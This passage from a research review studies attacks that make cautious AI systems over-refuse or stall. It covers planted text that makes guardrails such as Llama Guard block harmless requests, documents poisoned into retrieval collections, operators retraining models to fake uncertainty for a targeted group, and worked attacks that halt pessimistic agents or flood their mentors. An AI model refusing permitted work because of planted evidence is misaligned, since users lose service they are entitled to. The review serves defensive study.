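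One fault, involving an off-road object near a stopped vehicle, was probably a programming error that a patch could fix. The other eight are harder to fix because smaller margins might lead to real collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that change with the circumstances, for instance by shrinking when the car is moving slowly and needs less room. In the running example, this would be like adding a third action with a better worst case than Risky and a better payoff than Safe. They also suggest software that recognises suspicious arrangements of objects, but leave developing both ideas to future work.

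The researchers also tested the Autoware attack with real sensor data. For safety, a person drove the car and recorded the data along a 3.5-metre lane marked out in a car park, past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin. When the researchers ran Autoware on the recordings, it decided to stop in every frame, so the fault does not depend on perfect simulated data. However, the software never controlled the real car.

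### Evidence from the street

In 2018 the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball used a version of the game of chicken to argue that pedestrians will take advantage of cautious driverless cars. People hesitate to step in front of a human driver, who may be distracted or unwilling to stop. If they know a car will always yield, they can cross whenever they like, and the car moves slowly through a busy city.

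Early reports fit this prediction. Wan and colleagues note that Waymo, Volvo and Uber described human drivers "bullying" their driverless cars. Waymo's cars had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of their caution.

Wan and colleagues also describe a video of a Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones that were not blocking the road. Remote operators tried twice to help but made matters worse. A roadside team had to come, and the passenger arrived more than ten minutes late. The display inside the car showed that it had detected its surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspect that the planner was at fault, but Waymo had published no official explanation. In 2023, activists in San Francisco placed cones on the bonnets of robotaxis to disable them.

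These incidents show that cautious cars get stuck on real streets and that some people will exploit this. They provide little evidence about worst-case reasoning, because the companies don't publish their planners' decision rules. A car that stops for a cone on its bonnet may also be doing what its designers wanted, since an unexplained object on the car could be a sign of a crash.

### Making a classifier less certain

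An attacker can also try to increase the uncertainty that a system reports, instead of adding objects that trigger a fixed margin. Conformal prediction, a popular way to report uncertainty, replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of answers that has a chosen probability, such as 90 percent, of containing the true one.

Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, gives a short account of the method. Developers run the classifier on a set of calibration examples, whose correct labels they know. Each example gets a score that is higher when the classifier gave less probability to the correct label. The developers use these scores to choose a threshold q, and the set for a new example x contains every label whose score is low enough:

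C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}

Suppose a label's score is one minus the probability the classifier gives it, and the 90th-lowest score among 99 calibration images is 0.9. The classifier then gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.1 for 90 of those images, so the set for a new image includes every label with a probability of at least 0.1. A clear photograph of a cat may produce the set {cat}, while a blurred one may produce {cat, dog, fox}. The set will contain the true label at least 90 percent of the time, provided the new images come from the same source as the calibration images.

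This guarantee doesn't limit the size of the set. A set that lists every possible label always contains the right one but is useless. Cresswell cites evidence that people make more accurate decisions with smaller prediction sets. Anyone who plans for the worst label in the set is treating it as an ambiguity set, so an attacker can make that person more cautious by enlarging the set, without breaking the guarantee.

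Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that ordinary attacks on image classifiers already have this effect. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. On unaltered images, the prediction sets contained an average of 1.03 and 2.39 labels, respectively. The researchers then altered the images, changing each pixel value by at most about 3 percent of its range. The sets still contained the true label at about the target rate, but only because they now listed nearly every class.

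The standard defence, adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, kept the average set under attack to 2.54 labels on CIFAR-10 and 14.29 on CIFAR-100. More advanced versions often made the classifier more accurate under attack but less certain. One of these, MART, raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 47.8 to 48.7 percent, but the average set grew to 3.07 labels.

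Those attacks were designed to cause wrong answers, and the larger sets were a side effect. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack that aims directly at the size of the set. It looks for a small change ε to the image x that maximises

Σₖ σ( [fₖ(x + ε) − f_y(x + ε)] / T )

Here fₖ is the classifier's rating of label k, y is the true label, and σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1 whose steepness depends on T. The sum roughly counts the labels that the classifier rates at least as highly as the true one. Any prediction set that includes the true label must include these too, so the attacker doesn't need to know the defender's chosen coverage level.

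The table shows the average number of labels in the set on CIFAR-10, with a target coverage of 90 percent. Each row is a classifier with a different kind of adversarial training. The last one was trained against the new attack.

| Training | No attack | Ordinary attack | Attack on set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.00 | 7.07 | 7.29 |
| PGD | 4.15 | 4.47 | 4.50 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 3.97 | 4.02 |
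| MART | 1.29 | 5.19 | 5.40 |
| Trained against the new attack | 1.24 | 3.24 | 3.11 |

The attack more than doubled the average set size for three of the four standard classifiers, while coverage stayed close to 90 percent. But a strong ordinary attack did nearly as much damage, so most of the harm doesn't depend on targeting uncertainty. Training against the new attack helped, although the average set was still two and a half times as large under attack as without one.

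Coverage held partly because the researchers attacked the calibration images as well as the test images. This reasonably models a developer who expects attacks and calibrates for them. If the developer had calibrated on clean images, the same changes to new images could have pushed the true label out of the set. In this report's terms, calibrating on attacked images turns possible displacement into inflation.

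This method does not consider the worst case, because its threshold depends only on how the classifier usually performs. In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) add a worst-case rule. They assume that an attacker can change an image only within a known limit. For each label, they calculate the best score that label could have had on any image within the limit, and include the label if that score passes the threshold. When an attacker may have altered a limited number of calibration examples, they similarly choose the most cautious threshold consistent with such tampering.

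This protects coverage, but it can make the set easier to enlarge. The classifier described earlier includes labels with a probability of at least 0.1. If an attacker can shift any label's probability by up to 0.05, the cautious rule must include every label with an observed probability of at least 0.05. The attacker can then add a wrong label that started at 0.01 by raising it to 0.06, whereas under the ordinary rule the label would have had to start at 0.05 or more. Here the extra exposure does come from worst-case reasoning. Zargarbashi and colleagues make their rule's sets smaller, with the same guarantee, by calculating tighter limits on how much an attack can change the scores.

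### Text that makes a language model refuse

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add a guardrail, a separate program that checks requests or actions before they go through. Most security research on these safeguards is about getting harmful requests past them, but some is about making them block harmless requests.

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) tested this on general questions, programming tasks, mathematics and reading comprehension. Their attacker can insert a short piece of text into the template that a user's software adds to every request. A program searches for text that triggers the safeguard but would not look obviously harmful to a human reader.

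With full access to Llama Guard 3, an open guardrail model from Meta, the attack made the model block up to 98.9 percent of harmless requests with about 27 characters of text. When the attacker could only send queries and read the replies, the rate reached 86.6 percent. The researchers could attack OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o only through queries, and the highest rates were 52.7 and 15.5 percent. Text optimised against Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7 percent of requests to GPT-4o.

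Newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable. When the attack text appeared at a random place in the request, it caused the first version to block 53.5 percent of requests and the third to block 83.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers had paid too little attention to false alarms. The two defences they tested made the attack less effective, but the safeguard then caught fewer than 30 percent of unsafe requests and rejected more than 10 percent of harmless ones.

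An attacker who can edit a user's template already has a good deal of access and could do other damage. The advantage of this attack is that the user sees an ordinary refusal and may not suspect tampering. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) studies an attacker with less access. The targets are retrieval-augmented systems, in which a language model writes answers using the most relevant documents from a collection. The attacker can add one document to the collection, much as anyone can post a review on a public website, but can't change or delete the others.

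The researchers optimised each planted document to stop the system from answering one particular question. They tested six open models on up to 100 questions from each of two datasets. The attack blocked answers to between 28 and 73 percent of the questions that the system had previously answered, depending on the model, the dataset and the type of refusal they aimed for. The system retrieved five documents at a time, so honest documents usually outnumbered the planted one. The researchers also confirmed that the refusals were caused by the planted document's content, and not merely by the loss of the honest document it had replaced. The planted documents never turned up in searches for other questions, which would make the attack hard to notice.

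Some of the documents tested simply told the model to refuse. These often worked well, but they are instructions rather than evidence, so they fall outside the kind of attack considered here. The optimised documents are a closer match, although many are strange strings of words, and it isn't clear whether these make the model think an answer would be unsafe or simply confuse it.

There is some evidence that caution makes models more vulnerable to this attack. Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a standard safety benchmark tended to be more vulnerable. They suggest this is because the benchmark rewards reluctance to produce unsafe answers, and the attack exploits that reluctance. But higher-scoring models also differ in training and ability, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of caution. A test that varied only a model's willingness to refuse would be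 more informative.

Planted documents had less effect on larger models. In a test with ten questions, the attack blocked answers to three on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. All these models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes a related attack in which planted text diverts the model from the user's question to a harmful request, which the model then refuses.

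Newer systems still have this problem. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that planted text can make an AI agent's guardrail reason for up to 148 times as long as usual. It also shows that a guardrail that blocks every action it cannot check in time will deny service to honest users.

These safeguards do not use a maximin rule. A guardrail usually classifies a request as safe or unsafe, and its developers decide how readily it should raise an alarm. They may accept many false alarms because they consider a missed danger much worse. An expected-value maximiser would also accept them if it gave harm a large enough negative value. The attack makes a harmless request look dangerous, so it would work just as well on such an agent.

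### Operators who manufacture doubt

In the cases so far, someone outside the system makes it too cautious, but the company that runs it may also want it to be. Many systems abstain when their confidence is low and pass the case to a person or a slower process, much as a pessimistic agent may defer to a mentor. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) shows that an operator can use this feature to deny service to people it doesn't want to serve. For example, instead of openly rejecting certain applicants, a lender could label them "uncertain" and send them through a long review, hoping they give up.

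Their method, Mirage, retrains a model to be less confident about a chosen group while still giving the right answers. For people in that group, the training pushes the model towards these probabilities:

correct answer: ε + (1 − ε)/C
each other answer: (1 − ε)/C

C is the number of possible answers, and ε controls how much more probability the model gives the correct one. With two answers and ε = 0.2, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. If the operator sends every case with confidence below 0.7 to review, the whole group goes to review, even though the model's top answers are as accurate as before.

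In one experiment, a model predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. The researchers lowered its confidence only for applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted money for home improvements, about 2 percent of the data. Accuracy rose from 91.7 to 91.8 percent overall and from 93.6 to 93.7 percent for the targeted group, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong. The results were similar for four other datasets, including one in which the model estimated people's ages from photographs and the researchers lowered its confidence only for white men.

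The manufactured doubt is detectable because the model is right more often than its confidence suggests. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 60 percent confidence, about 60 percent of them are correct. In the loan experiment, confidence and accuracy differed by about 11 percentage points in the range that Mirage targeted. Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit that looks for such gaps. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the operator prove that the results came from the real model without revealing how the model works.

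The audit took less than half a second per loan applicant, but more than five minutes per photograph for the larger age model. It also needs test data that includes the targeted group. If the auditor doesn't know which group that is and has few examples from it, the gap may not show up. A gap doesn't prove dishonesty, since models are often badly calibrated by accident.

Mirage is weak evidence that an adversary can fool a cautious agent, because the operator changes the model directly. The operator deceives customers and regulators, who believe the model's reported uncertainty is real. The model also abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold, which is not a worst-case rule. But Mirage does show that an abstention rule can hide a deliberate refusal, especially when nobody measures how often the abstentions were necessary.

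Outsiders can also exploit a classifier's ability to abstain. Rabanser and colleagues describe 2023 work by Lorenz and colleagues in which attackers poison a classifier's training data or add triggers to its inputs so that it hands many cases to a fallback, such as a human reviewer. This can overwhelm the reviewers or make the service too expensive to run.

An audit of calibration might not catch an outside attack. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, the altered images were harder for the classifier to tell apart, and the larger sets contained the true label about as often as they should. An auditor who tested the system on those images would find its uncertainty justified.

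## Are AI agents built to be pessimistic for safety exposed to the same attack?

AI safety researchers have designed a few agents that do compare worst cases, unlike most of the systems in those tests. In theory, an adversary could easily inflate the worst case for at least one of these designs. Weak evidence for a disastrous model of the world is enough to stop the agent. Other designs need much stronger evidence because they still weigh disasters by how likely they are. So far this work consists of theorems and a few small simulations.

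### How the pessimistic agent chooses

Cohen and Hutter propose an agent that starts with a possibly infinite list of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. The agent gives every model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted well gain weight. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is a weighted average of its future rewards, with later rewards counting less.

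The agent then ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how pessimistic it is. These models are its ambiguity set. It judges each policy by the model in the set where that policy does worst:

choose the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all models ν in the set, of V(π, ν)

Here V(π, ν) is the expected value of π if ν is true. The weights only determine which models are in the set. Within the set, a model with a weight of 5 percent counts as much as one with a weight of 90 percent.

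The agent can also hand a decision to its mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. It keeps a second list of weighted models that predict what the mentor would do. At each step it draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, according to their weights, and calculates the value X of following that mentor in that world. It also draws a random positive number Z. If Y is the worst-case value of its own best policy, the agent defers when

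X > Y + Z

It also defers whenever Y is 0, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition. The agent therefore asks for help more often as its worst case gets worse.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. The designers don't have to describe the event or even know about it, but it must be simple enough for the agent's models to detect. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will never be the first to cause the event, with a probability of at least

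1 − (1 − β) / w_E

Here w_E is the prior weight of a doom model, which matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Before then, it predicts everything as well as the truth does, so no evidence can count against it. If β is high enough, the doom model stays in the set. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst case of 0, so the agent does something else or defers.

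Two further theorems show that, in the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's and the probability of deferring goes to 0. They assume that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum, and all the theorems assume that the true world is one of the agent's models.

An attacker who wants to stop the agent would promote models in which acting leads to a reward of 0. The safety proof relies on models of this kind, so the agent cannot exclude all of them without losing its safety guarantee.

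### A worked attack

This example is an illustration, not a published result. An agent with β = 0.95 has three models and can either act or stop. An attacker plants a report that is three times as likely under the third model as under either of the other two.

| Model | Weight before | Weight after | Value of acting | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.849 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.07 | 0.066 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
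| Third | 0.03 | 0.085 | 0 | 0.3 |

Before the report, the first two models have a total weight of 0.97, so the agent leaves out the third. Acting has a worst case of 0.7, so the agent acts. After the report, the third model outranks the second. The first and third have a total weight of only 0.934, so the agent needs all three to exceed 0.95. Acting now has a worst case of 0, so the agent stops. An expected-value maximiser with the same weights would still value acting at about 0.73 and carry on.

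The attacker used stronger evidence than necessary. Evidence of about 1.7 to one is enough to bring the third model into the set, while an expected-value maximiser would stop only if the evidence exceeded 53 to one.

The report also makes the agent more likely to defer. Suppose the mentor would act, the agent has drawn the first model, and Z is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2. Then X is 0.8. The report lowers Y from 0.7 to 0.3, which raises the probability that the agent defers from 0.05 to 0.25.

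Deferring to the mentor can end the attack. If the third model predicts that rewards stop as soon as anyone acts, the mentor can refute it by acting once and earning a reward. Averaged over the three models the agent might draw, the chance of deferring is about 0.23 at each step, so the mentor takes over after about four steps.

A more careful attacker would promote a model in which the disaster comes later, because a single action by the mentor would not refute it. But the disaster must still come soon enough to make acting look worse than stopping. If each reward counts 99 percent as much as the one before it, and acting earns 0.8 per step until the disaster, that means within 46 steps.

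A practical version of this agent might be easier to attack. In an informal account of Cohen and Hutter's design, Cohen suggests approximating the worst case with a second program, which searches for simple world-models that fit past observations but make the agent's plan look bad. An attacker who supplied some of those observations would help the program find such models.

### When the adversary is part of the environment

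The agent's world-models can depend on the whole history, so one of them may describe a world with an adversary who watches the agent and reacts. If that model is true, the theorems still apply.

Bayes' rule then limits what the adversary can achieve, because the true model accounts for its tricks. Cohen and Hutter use a standard inequality to show that the probability of the evidence ever cutting the true model's weight to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. In the three-model example, if the first model is true and correctly predicts how often the attacker plants reports, the probability that the evidence ever favours the third model by 53 to one is at most 2 percent. But evidence favouring the third model by 1.7 to one is enough to stop the pessimistic agent, and the limit on that probability is 59 percent, which is not much protection.

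There is no such limit if none of the agent's models includes the adversary, and the theorems then no longer apply.

If they do apply, the safety guarantee still holds under an inflation attack, because the attack only makes the agent more cautious. But the guarantee covers only the agent's own actions. An adversary who makes the agent defer to its mentor more often gets more chances to fool the mentor.

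The performance guarantee is weaker because it holds only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long the agent might take to match the mentor, so an adversary could delay the agent's progress for a long time without contradicting the theorem.

The guarantee also ignores past losses. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that results of this type compare the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current situation. If an attacker stops the agent until a valuable opportunity has passed, the agent still counts as doing well, because the mentor would face the same poor prospects from then on.

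Finally, the guarantee requires rewards to stay above zero, and an adversary who can cut them off would break that condition. Cohen notes that only the performance results would then fail, not the safety results, but an adversary who wants to stop the agent is attacking its performance.

### Safety requires letting in unlikely disasters

The example used a β of 0.95, but the safety theorem may need a much higher value. Suppose the doom model for some catastrophe has a prior weight of one in a million, and the designers want the agent to have at most a 1 percent chance of causing that catastrophe. By the formula above, 1 − β can then be at most one in a hundred million. Any model with a weight above 1 − β must be in the set, so the agent would have to plan for every disaster to which it gives a probability above one in a hundred million.

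Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period in which the mentor takes every action would raise the weights of the true model and the doom model together. This helps only up to a point, because the doom model is always less likely than the truth by a fixed factor.

At such a high β, an attacker may not need any evidence of danger. Suppose it places an unfamiliar object, such as a purple cone, in the agent's view. "Taking an action near a purple cone" is a simple event that has never happened, so the set may already include a model in which this event ends all rewards. Every action, including waiting, then has a worst case of 0, and the zero condition makes the agent defer. Once the mentor has acted near the cone without harm, the agent can carry on, and the attacker needs a new kind of object to make it defer again.

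Cohen says it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the work, adds that such an agent might always defer. If it did, an attacker would not need to do anything to stop it.

### How much work can an adversary make for the mentor?

An agent can make many requests to its mentor even if its probability of deferring goes to 0. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, for example, the mentor could expect about 2,000 requests in the first million steps, and the total would grow without limit.

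In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) prove finite bounds for a later design. Its agent maximises expected value instead of taking a worst case over models. It is cautious because it believes that rewards could fall as low as −L, where L is a large number, although true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once it has learned to expect rewards near 1, it sees little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value drops to −1 or below, and also at random moments to learn from what the mentor does.

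If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. A probability of 2/(L + 1) is enough to trigger a handover, which is 0.2 percent when L = 999. If the disaster follows only from acting, the agent can avoid it by stopping, and an even lower probability is enough to make it stop. With the values in the three-model example and a reward of −999 in the third model, a weight of about one in 2,000 on that model would stop the agent. An expected-value maximiser can be as easy to stop as a maximin agent if it believes that disasters are bad enough.

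Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which the agent hands over for safety is at most

L / (1 − γ) · ln(1 / w)

where γ is how much each reward counts relative to the one before it, and w is the prior weight of the true world. The bound holds even if the true world contains an adversary, as long as rewards never fall below 0. A more complicated adversary makes w smaller, but the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the adversary's description. Still, the number can be large. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = 1/1,000, it is about 690,000 steps.

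A separate theorem limits how often the agent can do worse than its best mentor, which covers the case where it stops without handing over. Over T steps, the total squared shortfall grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average shortfall approaches zero. But with L = 999, one term in the bound, 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), by itself exceeds the largest possible total until the agent has taken more than 10²⁰ steps. An attacker could therefore delay this agent for any realistic length of time without violating the bound.

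Lowering L would tighten both bounds but weaken the safety guarantee. To be sure that the agent is never the first to cause an event, L must be at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit of program length doubles the required L and the bound on handovers.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study the mentor's workload directly. Their agent does not use a worst case over models either. At each step an adversary chooses the situation, and the agent either acts or asks the mentor. Although the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, they prove that in general any such agent must either keep asking the mentor or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

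The result improves if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. Suppose a mentor brakes whenever a gap is narrower than some fixed width. An adversary who can choose exact gaps can always present one between the widest at which the mentor has braked and the narrowest at which it has not, so the agent keeps meeting gaps where it can't be sure what the mentor would do. If the adversary can choose only a reasonably spread-out distribution of gaps, few will fall in this uncertain range, and Plaut and colleagues give an agent whose rate of requests goes to 0, as does its total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's own. The amount of work an attacker can create for the mentor therefore depends partly on how precisely the attacker can control what the agent sees.

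### Infra-Bayesianism

Cohen and Hutter's guarantees require one of the agent's models to be exactly right. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, drops this assumption. An agent cannot perfectly model a world that contains other agents as complicated as itself, as Kosoy explains in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, and a capable adversary would be such an agent.

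An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example is a stream of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the others could be anything. Such a hypothesis is an ambiguity set, because it contains every distribution that fits the description. The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis. But it also has a prior over hypotheses, which it updates on evidence, so the value of a policy π is

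w₁ · (lowest value of π in H₁) + w₂ · (lowest value of π in H₂) + …

where w₁ is the weight of the hypothesis H₁, and so on. If the agent has one hypothesis, this is ordinary maximin. If every hypothesis contains a single distribution, it is ordinary expected value.

One critic objected that planning for the worst case seems unreasonable, since a person could always have a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy replied that the agent assumes the worst only about things it could not learn. One of its hypotheses can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn to rely on that hypothesis.

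The prior makes the agent harder to stop. In the three-model example, suppose one hypothesis covers the first two models, so that acting is worth at least 0.7, and a second covers the third model, where acting is worth 0. Stopping is worth 0.3 in both. If the second hypothesis has weight w, acting is worth 0.7(1 − w), which is more than 0.3 when w is below 4/7. If w starts at 3 percent, the attacker would need evidence favouring the second hypothesis by about 43 to one. That is close to the 53 to one needed for an expected-value maximiser and far above the 1.7 to one for Cohen and Hutter's agent.

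The two designs also differ when a model predicts disaster whatever the agent does. In Cohen and Hutter's agent, such a model reduces every policy's worst-case value to 0 and forces the agent to defer. In an infra-Bayesian agent, it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses.

This protection depends on how the designers group the models into hypotheses. If they combined all three into a single hypothesis, acting would have a worst case of 0 and the agent would stop, however unlikely the third model was. An infra-Bayesian agent is therefore most exposed when its designers decide that they cannot assign a probability to some danger.

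### The coded light again

Infra-Bayesianism also updates in its own way, which is relevant to the persuasion attacks. Kosoy says in the interview that updating each distribution separately can lead an agent to abandon the plan it made in advance, which is how the coded light defeats a maximin agent. To prevent this, an infra-Bayesian agent keeps two extra numbers for each distribution: the probability that the distribution gave to what the agent has seen, and the value that the agent's plan would have earned if the agent had seen something else.

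In the running example, where Risky yields 3 or 0 and Safe yields 1, the best advance plan is to take Risky whether the light is on or off. Suppose the light comes on. The table shows what each code implies, with each amount multiplied by 1/2, the probability of each state of the light.

| Code | Value from the light being off | Added by Risky now | Added by Safe now | Total with Risky | Total with Safe |
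|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (on means bad) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Reversed (on means good) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Risky's worst case is 1.5 and Safe's is 0.5, so the agent takes Risky, as planned. An agent that updated prior by prior would leave out the value from the light being off, so it would take Safe.

The infra-Bayesian update therefore prevents this attack. Because the update is dynamically consistent, Cheng's theorem also applies, so a maximin sender gains nothing from being ambiguous. As with a rectangular set, the protection fails if the agent's hypothesis allows an adversary to decide what the light means after it comes on.

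### A first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent. They tested it mainly on bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown odds. When they gave it a single distribution, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory requires.

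In one test, an agent chose between two arms, and an unknown process reset their odds before every pull. The first arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and the second arm's anything from 0.4 to 0.8. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. It would have done so even if the first arm had kept giving rewards more often. Aryal and colleagues defend this behaviour by arguing that an adversary might make the first arm look attractive and then lower its odds once the agent switched.

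This agent cannot fall for a planted pattern or benefit from a real one. If the first arm paid 70 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, the agent would keep choosing the second and earn an average of 0.3 less per pull indefinitely. The comparison with ordinary Bayesian agents is weak evidence for the infra-Bayesian approach, because those agents started certain of one extreme set of odds. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that treated all the permitted odds as equally likely would also have chosen the second arm.

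A second test is closer to an inflation attack. One arm paid 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, but in "risky" worlds the better arm occasionally lost 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and planned for the worse case. The Bayesian agents started with a specific probability for that. The table shows results for the infra-Bayesian agent and the simpler of two types of Bayesian agent. Regret is how much an agent's expected payoff fell short of the best possible.

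| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Rate of catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior, and far better than one that badly underestimated the danger. Planning for the worst case protected it from the effects of a wrong prior.

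When most worlds were safe, the pessimistic agent's median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing that arm 99 times. The median doesn't reflect the Bayesian agent's rare catastrophes, but including them probably wouldn't reverse the comparison. If each affected run had one catastrophe, catastrophes would add an average of about 15 to regret per run, still well below 39.6.

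An adversary who benefited when the agent avoided the better arm could therefore succeed without setting any traps, just by convincing the designers that traps were possible and that nobody could say how likely they were. The agent is then unlikely to discover that it is in a safe world, because it would learn this only by trying the arm it avoids.

Aryal and colleagues also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards the agent according to what it expects the agent to choose. The agent found the best strategy for every level of predictor accuracy they tested. But they had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

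The implementation handles only problems with a limited number of outcomes and a small number of hypotheses, where one choice doesn't affect the next. Its regret also grows in proportion to time, so it may never stop making suboptimal choices. None of the tests included a message that the agent could read before acting, so the protection against the coded light has been shown only in theory.

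## Would another decision rule be harder to exploit?

An infra-Bayesian agent resists the coded light because it updates differently. Designers could instead keep prior-by-prior updating and replace the maximin rule with a less extreme one. Economists and statisticians have proposed several, and the running example is a simple way to compare them. In that example, Safe yields 1, and Risky yields 0 in the bad state and 3 otherwise. After the coded light, the agent thinks the chance of the bad state could be 0 or 1, so a maximin agent takes Safe.

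### Counting the best case too

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed judging an action by a weighted average of its worst and best cases:

value = α · (worst case) + (1 − α) · (best case)

After the coded light, Risky is worth 3(1 − α), so the agent takes Safe only if α is above 2/3. An agent with α just above 1/2, which was typical of Dembo and colleagues' subjects, would still take Risky.

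The rule works here because the light could bring either good or bad news. A rumour that the bad state is certain adds only a bad possibility. If the agent started with a 1/2 chance of the bad state, Risky now has a best case of 1.5 and a worst case of 0. It is worth 1.5(1 − α), so the agent takes Safe whenever α is above 1/3. An adversary could therefore exploit an agent with α = 1/2 by using the rumour, but not the light. The agent would also respond to good rumours, which a maximin agent ignores. If it accepted that Risky might pay 1,000, it would value Risky at about 500, however improbable the story was.

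*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* sets out a theorem that explains this sensitivity to extremes. It applies to an agent that has transitive preferences and never ranks an action below one that does no better in any state. The agent must also not care which state brings which payoff, or whether someone describes one state as two. Only the best and worst cases can matter to such an agent.

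The proof starts with an agent that must be indifferent between getting 3 in the first of two states and getting it in the second. Splitting the first state in two makes no difference, so the agent is also indifferent between getting 3 in two states out of three and getting it in one. If one state pays 3 and another pays 0, the agent must therefore be indifferent to whether the third pays 0, 3 or anything in between. This means that no amount of moderate evidence can offset one extreme story for such an agent. *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 2011) presents such conditions as a way to characterise complete ignorance.

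### Weighting the models

An agent can avoid this by judging how plausible each model is. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that does so:

value of a = Σₚ μ(p) · φ(Eₚ[u(a)])

Here μ(p) is the weight the agent gives to the distribution p, and φ is an increasing function representing its attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the agent maximises expected value. If φ is concave, a distribution under which the action does badly lowers the total by more than one under which it does equally well raises it. Klibanoff and colleagues see separating beliefs (μ) from caution (φ) as a main advantage of their rule over maximin.

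Suppose φ(x) = xʳ, with r between 0 and 1, and the agent thinks the two codes are equally likely. After the light, Risky is worth ½ · 3ʳ and Safe is worth 1, so the agent takes Safe only if r is below about 0.63. The attack succeeds at r = 0.5, where Risky is worth 0.87, but fails at r = 0.8, where Risky is worth 1.20.

The weights also make a planted opinion less powerful. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks several experts for the odds of success and trusts some more than others. Suppose the manager's own experts all put the chance of the bad state at 1/2, and an adversary plants one who is sure of it. With r = 0.5, a manager who uses the smooth rule switches to Safe only if that expert gets more than 18 percent of the total weight. A maximin manager switches as soon as the expert is planted, and an expected-value maximiser switches at 33 percent.

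### Minimising regret

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. The regret of an action in a given state is how much better the best action for that state would have done. Under this rule, the agent picks the action whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

After the coded light, Risky could cause a regret of 1, if the state is bad. Safe could cause a regret of 2, if the state is good. The agent takes Risky, so the attack fails. (If it can randomise, it takes Risky two thirds of the time, which lowers the largest regret to 2/3.)

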